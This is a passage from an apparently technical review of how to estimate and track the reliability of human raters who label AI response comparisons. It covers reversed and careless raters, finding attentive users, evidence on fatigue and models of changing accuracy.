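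Hosseini and colleagues also used their method to train simulated robots. In a task called Sweep-Into, one of the four simulated raters always favoured the worse behaviour. The robot trained with learned trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The success rate stayed near zero with PEBBLE, the standard method they built on, which treats all raters equally. A method that filters out suspicious labels reached about half the success rate of learned trust. When that rater guessed instead, the robots learned something under every method, and the differences between methods were smaller.

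On a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable raters, two guessers and one reversed rater produced a score of 533. Replacing the reversed rater with a third guesser lowered the score to 263. A reversed rater was more useful than a guesser in three of the four cases where the researchers could compare the two.

They also tried the Crowd-BT formula on the walking task. It learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for learned trust, then dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training. But the researchers had given each simulated rater a $\beta$, which may have favoured the method that estimates $\beta$. All the raters in these experiments were simulated, and real raters are unlikely to fall so neatly into reliable, guessing and reversed groups.

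The method's guarantee is also weaker when raters share no comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the scores and trust values, up to a common scale and direction, if shared comparisons link all the raters. The raters in their experiments had no such links, so the method relied on the shared reward model instead. This could fail if only one rater labels legal questions and she misreads the buttons. Unless the model has learned something relevant from other subjects, it can fit her labels equally well by treating them as reversed or by trusting them and reversing its scores for legal answers. Assigning each subject to several raters at random makes this much less likely.

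### When to reverse a rater's labels

Reversing a rater's labels is legitimate when the task has a right answer or a written rule and the labels consistently mean the opposite of what the collector thinks they mean. Chen and colleagues mention malicious raters and raters who misunderstand the criteria. For example, a rater asked to mark the more harmful response might mark the safer one throughout. Her judgement may be excellent, and reversing her labels recovers it.

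On matters of opinion, reversing votes can count a minority's votes as support for the majority. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people prefer a blunt answer and 30 a gentle one. Suppose each person keeps the same preference across many such pairs. The model learns to score blunt answers higher and assigns negative trust to the 30. It then counts their votes for gentle answers as votes for blunt ones, so apparent support for blunt answers rises from 70% to 100%. Dismissing all 30 would also give 100%, but reversing their votes makes the result look as if it came from 100 people instead of 70.

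A negative $\beta$ can come from misreading the buttons or from having unusual opinions, since both produce consistent disagreement. Gold questions whose answers don't depend on taste can separate the two, because a rater with unusual taste will usually get them right and one who has misread the buttons will usually get them wrong. A rater who is guessing has only a 2% chance of getting five or fewer right out of 20, and reversing a guesser's labels by accident does little harm because they were random to begin with.

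Raters who reverse only some of their labels need different treatment. In Hosseini and colleagues' simulations, a rater who reversed half of her labels ended up with trust near zero, and one who reversed a quarter ended up slightly above zero. If a real rater misread the instructions in her first week and then corrected herself, the collector should reverse only that week's labels. Asking her what she thought the buttons meant is often the simplest approach.

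### Skill that varies by subject

A single $\beta$ also misdescribes someone who knows one subject well. Suppose a doctor has $\beta = 2$ on medical questions and 0.5 on poetry, and a poet has the reverse. When two responses differ by 1, each chooses the better one 88% of the time in her own field and 62% in the other. If the collector assigns questions at random, the average is 75%. Sending medical questions to the doctor and poetry questions to the poet raises it to 88%, but a model with one $\beta$ per rater would give both people similar values, so it would provide no reason to assign questions this way.

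Estimating a separate $\beta$ for each rater and subject leaves fewer labels for each estimate. If a rater's $\beta$ is 1 and the scores are already known, 100 labels on pairs whose scores differ by 2 give a 95% interval of about 0.3 either way. Split evenly across five subjects, the same labels give an interval of about 0.7 either way for each subject. The collector can reduce this uncertainty by pulling each subject's estimate towards the rater's overall value. She can also base her starting guess on what she knows about the rater, such as a medical degree.

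Researchers have made some progress on learning such differences from data. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods in which $\beta$ varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background. They also describe a method that chooses the next conversation and rater together, to learn as much as possible about the reward model.

*The Expertise Problem*, a 2022 paper by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, studied teachers whose skill depends on the situation. According to Hosseini and colleagues, its methods took each simulated teacher's areas of expertise as input instead of estimating them. Related work on active teacher selection examines how to choose which teacher should answer each question. Barnett and colleagues assumed that every teacher's $\beta$ was known, while a later method by Freedman and colleagues can infer teachers' characteristics during selection. Collecting labels from new raters is harder,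 because the collector must learn what each rater is good at while also paying for useful labels.

The most skilled rater isn't always the most informative. A label from a rater with skill $\beta$ provides $\beta^2p(1-p)$ units of Fisher information about the score difference, where $p$ is the probability that the rater chooses the first response. When the responses are equally good, a rater with $\beta = 1$ provides four times as much information as one with $\beta = 0.5$. When they differ by 4, the rater with $\beta = 0.5$ provides about 1.5 times as much. The more skilled rater would choose the same response almost every time whether the difference were 4 or 6, but the less skilled rater's mistakes give some idea of how large the difference is. A collector who only wants to know which response is better should still ask the more skilled rater.

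Chen and colleagues built a similar choice into Crowd-BT. At each step, the method picks the rater and pair expected to give the most information, with an adjustable weight on information about the rater. In one simulation with that weight set to zero, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the method kept assigning comparisons to bad raters it had never tested. When the weight was too high, the method used its early labels to test raters and gained little information about the objects.

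On real judgements of reading difficulty, the paper reports reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels, or about 380. The best accuracy was about 70%, so 90% of it is about 63%. Random ordering would get 50%, so those labels brought about two-thirds of the possible improvement, and the saving in labels is still large.

### Finding attentive users with two unequal models

A developer can't choose what users ask, so she can't easily give them gold questions or repeats. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose controlling the answers instead, by showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while users who click at random will choose each model half the time.

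Let $\mu$ be the average probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's response. A user with attentiveness $\eta_j$ then chooses that model with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

The calculation doesn't use the text of the questions or answers, only how often each user chose each model.

Consider a user who picks the stronger model 14 times in 20 when $\mu = 0.7$. An attentive user picks it with probability 0.7 each time and a random one with probability 0.5, so the odds are

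$$\frac{0.7^{14}\times 0.3^{6}}{0.5^{20}} = 1.4^{14}\times 0.6^{6} = 5.2$$

to 1 in favour of attentive. If half of all users are attentive, the probability that she is one of them is 84%. If only a fifth are, it is 56%.

The developer doesn't know that share, so Cai and Li estimate it with EM. The simplest version has two kinds of users, each with its own level of attentiveness. The expectation step calculates the probability that each user is of each kind. The maximisation step then finds the shares and attentiveness levels that best fit the data, given those probabilities.

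In this example of one round, the attentiveness levels stay fixed at 1 and 0, and attentive and inattentive users start with equal shares. The user above is joined by two others, who chose the stronger model 10 and 17 times out of 20. The three users' probabilities of being attentive are 84%, 15% and 99%, respectively. The average, 66%, becomes the new share of attentive users, which raises the first user's probability to 91%.

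With twenty comparisons per user, the developer still misjudges many users. If she keeps those who choose the stronger model at least 13 times, she rejects 23% of the fully attentive users and keeps 13% of those who choose at random. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes about 62 comparisons per user. Eight are enough if the second model is much weaker, so that $\mu = 0.98$, but then nearly every comparison shows the user a plainly inferior answer.

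The method also requires a value for $\mu$. A user would choose the stronger model 60% of the time if $\mu = 0.6$ and she is fully attentive, or if $\mu = 1$ and her attentiveness is only 0.2. Collecting more clicks can't distinguish these cases. Cai and Li suggest ruling out implausible values or having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate $\mu$. With 30 labels and a true value of 0.7, that estimate could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction. This error would distort every user's estimated attentiveness, but it wouldn't change the ranking of users who had made the same number of comparisons. It therefore matters less if the developer keeps a fixed share of users, chosen from the top of the ranking.

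### Training on the attentive users

Cai and Li tested this kind of filter by training a language model with DPO. They simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. When attentive, a simulated user chose the response that an existing reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose at random. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before training.

| Source of prompts | Simulated users | Trained on all users | Trained on the top 80% |
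|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% with $\eta = 0.98$, 20% with $\eta = 0.2$ | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | $\eta$ varies around an average of 0.75 | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% with $\eta = 0.98$, 20% with $\eta = 0.2$ | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | $\eta$ varies around an average of 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four cases, even though it left less data. But in two of them, the researchers kept exactly the share of users they had made attentive, and a developer wouldn't know that share. The best share to keep depended on how many users were careless.

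The two models were also very unequal. On UltraFeedback, a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger one in 98% of comparisons, so a rule that always chose it would match that user's choices 98% of the time without any user data. A simulated user with $\eta = 0.75$ matched them only 87.5% of the time. The experiment with $\mu = 0.74$ is a fairer test of what users contribute, and there filtering raised the win rate from 60% to 64%. With two equally strong models, the win rate stayed at 59% because the clicks gave no information about attentiveness.

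### Attentive users with unusual taste

Cai and Li's main analysis assumes $\mu$ is the same for everyone, but it could differ because users ask different questions and want different things from the answers. A programmer might ask hard questions on which the stronger model wins 90% of careful comparisons. If she pays attention only half the time and guesses otherwise, she chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, the same rate as a fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.7$.

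Differences in taste cause the more troubling errors. Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers and a user likes short ones. She reads everything carefully and picks the stronger model 10 times out of 20. At $\mu = 0.7$, the method gives odds of 5.7 to 1 that she is clicking at random. If she picks it only 6 times, the method rates her even lower, although her choices are further from random. A filter would remove users like her, and the trained system would learn to write longer answers than its users want.

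Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. Grouping by subject helps with the programmer, because experts can estimate how often the stronger model gives better code. It doesn't help much with taste. If a group of users chooses each model half the time, we can't tell from their clicks alone whether they are careless or have no preference, and an expert's labels would reveal only the expert's taste.

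Other patterns in the user's choices may help. If she chose the shorter answer in 18 of the 20 comparisons, she almost certainly wasn't clicking at random, since random clicking would favour short answers that strongly only about once in 5,000 times. But she might have chosen short answers to avoid reading long ones. A developer could look at the comparisons in which one answer has a fault that isn't a matter of taste, such as code that doesn't run. If the user rejects those answers even when they are shorter, the developer has good reason to keep her other labels, including the unusual ones.

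## Finding out whether raters tire

The methods for estimating skill give each rater one fixed value, such as an accuracy, an attentiveness $\eta$ or a rationality parameter $\beta$. That value can't distinguish a rater who is right 95% of the time in the morning and 75% in the evening from one who is right 85% of the time all day. If a collector knew when a rater's accuracy fell, she could give the later labels less weight or avoid buying them.

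The largest study of whether people tire of judging one item after another found almost no decline over several months, while some smaller studies found large declines within a day. To reconcile these findings, we need to separate fatigue from other things that change with time.

### What fatigue should look like

Boredom, practice and changed standards can alter a rater's labels over time just as fatigue can, but they leave different traces.

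| Cause | Speed | Accuracy | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Slower, or faster if she starts skipping text | Falls during a session | Recovers |
| Boredom | Often faster | Falls, especially on routine items | May recover, but a new task or a bonus may work as well |
| Practice | Faster | Rises, then levels off | Keeps most of the gain |
| Changed standards | Little change | Rises or falls, depending on whether the new standard is closer to the target | Stays changed |

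Speed is a poor guide to fatigue, because a rater who speeds up may be practised, bored or tired. Recovery after rest is a better guide. Suppose a new rater gains 4 points of accuracy from practice on her first day and loses 4 points to fatigue. She starts and ends the day at 85%, so neither effect shows. The next morning she starts at 89%, because rest has removed the fatigue and left the gain from practice.

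A decline over weeks needs an explanation other than ordinary fatigue, because raters sleep between sessions. They may have lost interest, begun to read the instructions differently or failed to recover fully between shifts. A collector can detect such a decline by comparing the same hour of the day in different weeks. Daily averages won't reveal ordinary fatigue. If a rater's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% every day and recovers overnight, her daily average stays at about 90%.

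### Nine million labels over several months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million pieces of work by Mechanical Turk workers. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The description work ran for nine months and the other two tasks for three. The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours, and compared the start of each person's work with the end.

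| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The paper gives the average fall as 1.5%, which is larger than either fall in the table and doesn't reflect the rise in the last row. Either way, the change is small. Individual workers moved by about 3 points on average, some up and some down. People also checked faster, taking 3.4 seconds per item instead of 4.5. Since their accuracy didn't fall, practice most likely explains the extra speed.

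Workers' descriptions became slightly more repetitive, a decline that measuring accuracy did not detect. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. About 7% of the people who wrote descriptions relied heavily on generic phrases that were true of almost any picture, which saved effort without causing errors. Someone who compares AI responses might similarly learn to save effort by picking the longer one.

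Among people who wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks also predicted accuracy on the last tenth, with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average for everyone. Hata and colleagues conclude that requesters can cut back on attention checks once they have identified good workers. That may be reasonable for captions, but a collector who did this would not notice when a worker had a bad afternoon or sold their account.

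### Changing the pass mark

A worker's accuracy might stay constant because she does just enough to get paid. To test this, the researchers had 1,134 workers judge whether short descriptions matched images. Each task contained 58 judgements, three of which were attention checks with known answers. The researchers scored each worker on her last 30 checks and normally rejected her work if that score fell below a threshold. They randomly set the threshold at 96% or 70%, and either showed workers their score and the threshold or told them only whether they had passed.

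| Threshold | Average score, workers who saw their score | Average score, workers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the threshold nor the visible score significantly affected accuracy. Workers who knew they needed only 70% still averaged almost 94%. This agrees with the typo experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which the exact threshold for a bonus mattered little as long as workers could reach it.

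The threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below it. Almost everyone with the 70% threshold kept working, even after a stretch of poor work. Hata and colleagues infer that workers leave when they can't meet the requirement, rather than adjusting their quality to it.

However, a 96% threshold allows only one mistake in 30 checks. A worker with 94% accuracy, which was about average, would meet it only 46% of the time. Even one with 98% accuracy would miss it 12% of the time. Many of those who left were therefore probably ordinary workers.

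The checks were also very easy. In one, the text "A very tall sailboat" accompanied a picture of a woman in a white dress. Workers save little effort by getting this wrong, so they have little reason to aim for 70%. The experiment shows that people kept looking at the pictures, but not whether they would keep reading two long answers closely.

### When the people who tire go home

Hata and colleagues suggest that workers avoided fatigue by stopping or taking breaks when they felt tired, which Mechanical Turk workers can do at any time. Someone who stops after two hours because her attention is fading never produces the bad labels she would have given in the fourth hour. The data therefore show that people who choose their own hours stay accurate, but they don't show whether contractors on fixed shifts do too.

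When some raters leave, the group's average accuracy can also rise despite fatigue or fall without it. Suppose two raters are right 95% and 75% of the time, an average of 85%. If the weaker rater leaves and the stronger one tires and falls to 90%, the average rises by 5 points. If the stronger rater leaves instead and the weaker one stays at 75%, the average falls by 10 points although nobody has tired.

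Comparing each rater only with herself, as Hata and colleagues did, avoids this mistake, but we still don't know how the people who left would have done if they had stayed. Suppose half of a group loses 2 points of accuracy an hour and the other half loses 10. If those who tire quickly go home after the first hour, the measured loss in later hours is only 2 points an hour, whereas the whole group would have averaged 6.

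### Why easy tasks say little about hard comparisons

The long-term workers judged pictures, needing only a few seconds per check, and most of them were right most of the time. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes to judge an argument about a long passage, and they had to find evidence, remember it and notice what was missing. A tired person may still see that a picture contains no sailboat but miss an invented quotation. Hata and colleagues limit their findings to short labelling tasks.

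Measuring accuracy against the majority causes a further problem on hard items. In the checking task, three workers voted on each question, and the researchers counted a vote as accurate if it matched the majority. A worker disagrees with that majority only if the other two both vote against her. If she is right with probability $a$, the other two are each right with probability $b$, and all three err independently, then

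$$P(\text{disagree}) = a(1-b)^2 + (1-a)b^2.$$

When her accuracy falls by 10 points, her agreement with the majority falls by $10(2b-1)$ points, where $b$ is the probability that the majority is right. This is 8 points if the majority is right 90% of the time, but only 2 points if it is right 60% of the time. On hard comparisons, a rater could therefore become much less accurate while her agreement with the majority barely changed.

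The researchers checked that the majority vote was a good standard for their tasks. It matched their judgement on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000, and when other workers voted six months later, the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. A collector couldn't expect agreement this high on two essays of similar quality.

### Declines within a session

CIFAR-10H is a public dataset that records the order in which people worked. Its 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and answered 10 attention checks. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, compared each person's first 100 photographs with the second 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

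Some of those falls could be luck. Someone whose true accuracy stays at 94.9% has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing more than 10 points worse in the second half, so we would expect one or two such falls in the dataset. But the chance is about 3% for someone whose true accuracy is 80%. If a tenth of the workers had that accuracy, about eight of them would show a large fall without tiring. Luck would also produce about as many large rises as falls, but Mou and colleagues don't report the number of rises.

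Chance can't explain the most striking cases. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. Another worker's accuracy fell to about 15% around the halfway point and soon returned to its earlier level. Other people classified the same photographs correctly, so the pictures weren't unusually hard. The second worker recovered within the same session, which suggests a distraction or a mix-up with the buttons more than fatigue.

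The 0.7% also excludes people who tired only slightly. A worker whose accuracy fell from 97% to 92% would be making more than twice as many mistakes but would not be among the 18. The average change across all 2,571 workers would be more informative, because with that many people the collector could measure it to within about 0.2 percentage points. It would still describe only a short session of easy work.

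Radiology offers evidence from harder judgements. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read breast X-rays in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Another study they cite compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions after senior review. The two versions became less similar over the working day, but more similar again after the midday break. This recovery was weaker towards the end of the week.

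Fatigue would produce a fall that partly reverses after lunch, and the weaker recovery later in the week could mean that tiredness accumulates. But similarity between reports isn't a direct measure of accuracy, and the cases or the reviewers may also change over the day. The radiology results make fatigue more plausible for experts who judge long AI responses, but we can't use them to estimate how large it would be.

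### Evening shifts and long records

Test scoring resembles AI rating more closely, because scorers read text and apply written rules. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) studied 1,329 people who scored American school pupils' short answers on a scale from 0 to 2. The scoring company mixed some answers that experts had already scored into the ordinary work. The analysis used 644,670 scores on these hidden answers.

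Scorers differed from the experts by about 0.16 points on average, and by 0.012 points more on evening shifts (95% interval 0.001 to 0.023). If every extra error was one point, that is 12 more wrong scores in 1,000.

Longer sessions can't explain this difference, because evening shifts lasted 3.75 hours and day shifts 6.5. Evening scorers may have arrived tired from another job, or different sorts of people may have chosen evenings. The comparison doesn't follow the same scorers across both shifts.

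As a group, the scorers' accuracy did not change over days and weeks, although individuals varied considerably from day to day. Supervisors used the hidden answers to find struggling scorers and give them feedback, which may have corrected some declines before they grew large. Palermo is therefore good evidence that a supervised team can stay accurate for weeks, but weaker evidence about unsupervised raters.

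Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) published a larger record from the Chinese technology company NetEase in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*. It contains six million timestamped labels that 2,413 workers gave over about six months. On some sets of tasks, a worker's accuracy differed from her overall average by more than 50 points. The tasks included comparing gestures, facial expressions and faces, so some of these gaps may come from workers being better at some subjects than others, or from unusually hard sets.

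The researchers looked more closely at two workers who had each given more than 50,000 labels. Each worker's accuracy on one set of tasks correlated moderately (above 0.3) with their accuracy on the next few sets. Good and bad periods tended to last, but a run of easy or hard sets would have the same effect. The dataset shows that a single accuracy figure for a worker can be badly wrong for a particular day. Other researchers could use its timestamps to test whether accuracy recovers after a gap in the work.

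### Changed standards and the order of items

Raters' standards can shift long before the raters tire. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 240 workers scored only five items each, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items received lower scores when they came later, and the best item received somewhat higher ones. Workers apparently avoided extreme scores until they knew what the other items were like. They were distinguishing the items better later in the sequence, though a collector who saw only the falling scores might have blamed fatigue.

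A rater's score for an item can also move towards the scores they gave earlier items. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave over five days to English essays, which software distributed at random. On a 20-point scale, an essay scored 1.8 points higher if all nine of the rater's previous essays had received high scores than if none had. That extreme case was rare, and the more common difference between four high scores and one had an effect of about 0.6 points.

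The researchers suggest that tired or bored raters may lack the energy to judge each essay afresh, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that a rater's leniency drifts. If she is generous for an hour, she will give many high scores in a row even if no score influences the next. Raters who became careless should also have become more erratic, but the unexplained variation in scores did not depend on an essay's place in the sequence. More experienced raters showed less of the effect, and seven of the 88 showed no clear effect.

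The order of texts can also push scores the other way. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater, after several highly subjective texts, noticed herself giving the next ones lower subjectivity scores than she otherwise would have. Comparing two responses side by side may reduce such effects, because the rater has a fresh reference point each time, but it doesn't remove them if her idea of "better" gradually changes.

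Long runs of identical labels are another possible warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and their agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, a pattern the paper calls "autopilot".

The runs could also have grown because one label became more common. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5. If one label makes up 60% of the items and the others 20% each, the average is 1.8, even when raters work carefully. Pairwise comparisons make a cleaner test because software can shuffle the positions. An attentive rater's choices of left and right should then have an average run of 2 throughout the session, so a steady increase is hard to explain by the content.

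A small check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to distinguish a changed standard from fatigue. Two people judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. They saw the passages in random order, with 80 hidden repeats each. One kept her original label on 61 repeats and the other on 67. For passages from 2026, the second person labelled 5.6% annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which she labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue should have changed the rate during each batch, and the rate should have returned to its old level after the break, so a new standard is more likely.

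### What is known about AI responses

No published study seems to measure how accuracy changes within a session when raters compare language-model responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to audit such changes, which they treat only as a possibility.

The closest available evidence is about rating speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words on six qualities. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, so the whole job took roughly five hours. The researchers plotted each person's times in order and found no sign of rushing towards the end.

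A steady pace doesn't prove steady attention, since a rater can skim from the start. The fastest rater's median was 108 seconds per pair. Reading 900 words in that time requires 500 words a minute and leaves no time for the six judgements. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, and the task depended heavily on taste, so there was no simple measure of accuracy to compare with the times.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a survey of seven raters after they finished the work. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed her labels and two answered "maybe". Such answers are worth collecting, but people can be poor judges of their own tiredness. Hata and colleagues cite research in which workers misjudged how much rest they needed.

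One paper, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), gives hourly figures for side-by-side preference labelling. It claims that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters only chose a response, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 when they used the paper's own method, which also records hesitation. If 0.08 means 8 percentage points of accuracy, a rater who starts at 90% would fall to 50%, the level expected from guessing, after five hours.

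Each group had only five raters, so one person could produce most of the difference. If four raters didn't decline at all and the fifth lost 0.40 an hour, the group's average decline would still be 0.08 an hour. These figures are best treated as an untested claim for a new method. A labelling company's claim that its raters stay sharp all day deserves the same caution. The company probably has the timestamps and gold scores needed to check this, and a customer can ask to see accuracy by hour worked.

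### A test for fatigue

A collector can run her own test with a few changes to ordinary work.

1. Give each rater the items in a different random order. If the hard items come last, everyone will seem to tire.
2. Spread gold questions of varying difficulty across the whole session, and add some repeated items. Easy gold questions alone would miss fatigue that affects only close reading.
3. Record when each rater starts, pauses and stops, and whether she chose to stop or had reached the end of her shift.
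4. Vary the starting times, so that the third hour of work doesn't always fall in the late afternoon.

She can then fit a regression that compares each rater with herself. If a rater has worked for $h$ hours since her last long rest and has been on the project for $d$ days, the chance that she answers a gold question correctly is approximately

$$P(\text{correct}) = a_j + f h + g d.$$

Here $a_j$ is rater $j$'s own starting level, $f$ is the change per hour of work and $g$ is the change per day on the project. Because every rater has her own $a_j$, a weak rater leaving can't raise the estimate for the others. Suppose the fit gives $f = -0.02$ and $g = 0.005$. A rater then loses 6 points over a three-hour session and starts the next day half a point above where she started the day before. The loss resembles fatigue because it goes away overnight, and the lasting daily gain resembles the effect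 of practice.

The formula assumes a straight line, so the collector should also plot accuracy by hour. Raters may be steady for two hours and then decline quickly, or improve for the first ten minutes while they settle in.

Such a test needs many gold questions. Suppose 40 raters each work ten three-hour sessions, and each session has 60 comparisons, including 10 gold questions. That gives 4,000 gold answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% over a session, the test will detect the drop about 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. At three minutes a question and the average trainer's pay of $31 an hour, the gold answers cost $6,200.

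The same data are almost useless for judging one rater. Each rater answers 100 gold questions, so the estimate of how far her accuracy falls over a session has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. The collector can learn whether raters on her project tire on average, but she shouldn't dismiss a rater because of one bad session.

On matters of taste, the collector has to rely on repeated questions instead, and she needs far more of them if people often change their answers, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. She should compare how often people give the same answer to questions repeated early in a session and to those repeated late, and not expect perfect agreement in either group.

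The regression still can't account for people who leave because they are tiring. The collector can deal with this by randomly assigning raters to sessions of one, two or three hours and paying them for the full time. The longer sessions then contain the same mix of people as the shorter ones, as long as few raters drop out. If many do, she should compare the last labels of those who left with the labels others gave at the same hour. A sharp decline in label quality just before people leave would suggest that the remaining data understate fatigue.

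A drop in accuracy that disappears after a break could be due to boredom instead of fatigue. The collector can test this by switching a random half of the raters to a different task of similar length and difficulty midway through the session, while the others continue as before. If the new task restores accuracy as much as a rest does, she can vary the work instead of shortening the day.

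## Modelling changing reliability and planning sessions

The fatigue test measures how raters change on average, so it can't show whether a particular rater is paying attention now. A collector needs to know this before she trusts the rater's latest labels or suggests a break. The rater's answers to recent gold questions are the best evidence, but there are few of them, and older answers may date from when the rater was less tired. Models of changing reliability assume different patterns of change in accuracy, so they give different weight to older answers.

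### Four ways to track accuracy

A moving average assumes the least. After each gold question, the collector updates her estimate of the rater's accuracy:

$$\hat a_t = (1-w)\,\hat a_{t-1} + w\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the weight on the newest result. With $w = 0.1$, one miss lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%. The estimate is about as precise as a plain average of the last 19 gold questions, so its margin of error is about 13 points for a rater who is right 90% of the time. If her accuracy suddenly falls, the estimate takes seven gold questions to reflect half of the fall. The method needs only her results on the gold questions, in order.

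A logistic curve assumes that accuracy depends on $h$, the hours worked since the last long rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) = a_{\text{low}} + \frac{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}}{1+e^{k(h-h_0)}}.$$

Accuracy starts near $a_{\text{high}}$ and ends near $a_{\text{low}}$. It is halfway between them at $h_0$, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. If $a_{\text{high}}$ is 90%, $a_{\text{low}}$ is 60%, $h_0$ is three hours and $k$ is 2, a rater is right 89% of the time after one hour, 86% after two, 75% after three and 64% after four. To fit the curve, the collector needs start and stop times, and gold questions that continue into the last hour. One rater seldom supplies enough data to fit all four numbers, so the collector can give everyone the same $k$ and $h_0$ and let only the starting level differ. The curve can forecast a rater's accuracy before the day's first gold question, but it can't account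 for a bad night's sleep.

A two-state model suits sudden lapses. It treats the rater as either attentive or disengaged, and infers her hidden state from her answers. Suppose she gets 90% of gold questions right when attentive and 50% when disengaged. If $p$ is the probability that she is attentive, a miss changes it to

$$p' = \frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.5\,(1-p)}.$$

A disengaged rater is five times as likely as an attentive one to give a wrong answer, so each wrong answer divides the odds that the rater is paying attention by five. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 1.8. If the probability of attention starts at 95%, three wrong answers in a row lower it to 79%, then 43%, then 13%.

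That calculation assumes she stays in one state throughout. To allow for changes, the collector adds a step between gold questions:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p'(1-b) + (1-p')\,r,$$

where $b$ is the chance that an attentive rater disengages and $r$ the chance that a disengaged one recovers. With $b = 0.01$ and $r = 0.19$, raters are attentive 95% of the time in the long run.

| Latest gold result | Probability of attention, state fixed | Probability of attention, state can change |
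|---|---|---|
| None yet | 95% | 95% |
| First miss | 79% | 79% |
| Second miss | 43% | 48% |
| Third miss | 13% | 21% |
| Then one right | 21% | 50% |
| Then two right | 33% | 72% |
| Then three right | 47% | 86% |

The model that allows changes is slower to classify a rater as disengaged and much quicker to classify her as attentive again. After a long good record, however, it detects disengagement sooner. If she has answered 45 of 50 gold questions correctly, the fixed-state model needs 14 consecutive misses to rate her more likely disengaged than attentive, while the model that allows changes never needs more than three.

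The collector can estimate $b$, $r$ and the two accuracies by applying EM to many raters' gold results. Gold questions must come often enough to catch a lapse. At $r = 0.19$, a lapse lasts about five gold questions on average, but one that starts and ends between two gold questions goes undetected.

Accuracy may also wander without settling into distinct states. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, developed a method for this case that also chooses which raters to ask. In a simple model of this kind,

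$$a_t = a_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, s^2),$$

with accuracy kept between 50% and 100%. The size of a typical step is $s$. Donmez and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents the rater's current accuracy by a large set of weighted guesses. At each step, the software shifts every guess slightly at random, then gives more weight to those that fit the latest answer. Take just three equally weighted guesses of 90%, 80% and 60%, which average 77%. They give a miss probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%, so after a miss their weights become 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the average falls to 70%.

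Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracked accuracy well without gold labels and predicted the true labels better than a majority vote of all raters on every item. Without gold labels, such a method needs several raters to label the same items, and like all methods of this kind, it does poorly when most raters share an error.

With gold questions, the wandering model is close to a moving average whose weight $w$ is roughly $s/\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, where $a$ is the rater's accuracy and $s$ is the typical change in accuracy between gold questions. For a rater who is right 90% of the time and whose accuracy typically moves by one point between gold questions, $w$ should be about 0.03. Even with this weight, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these models will detect small changes in one person's accuracy.

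### Recovering drift that researchers created

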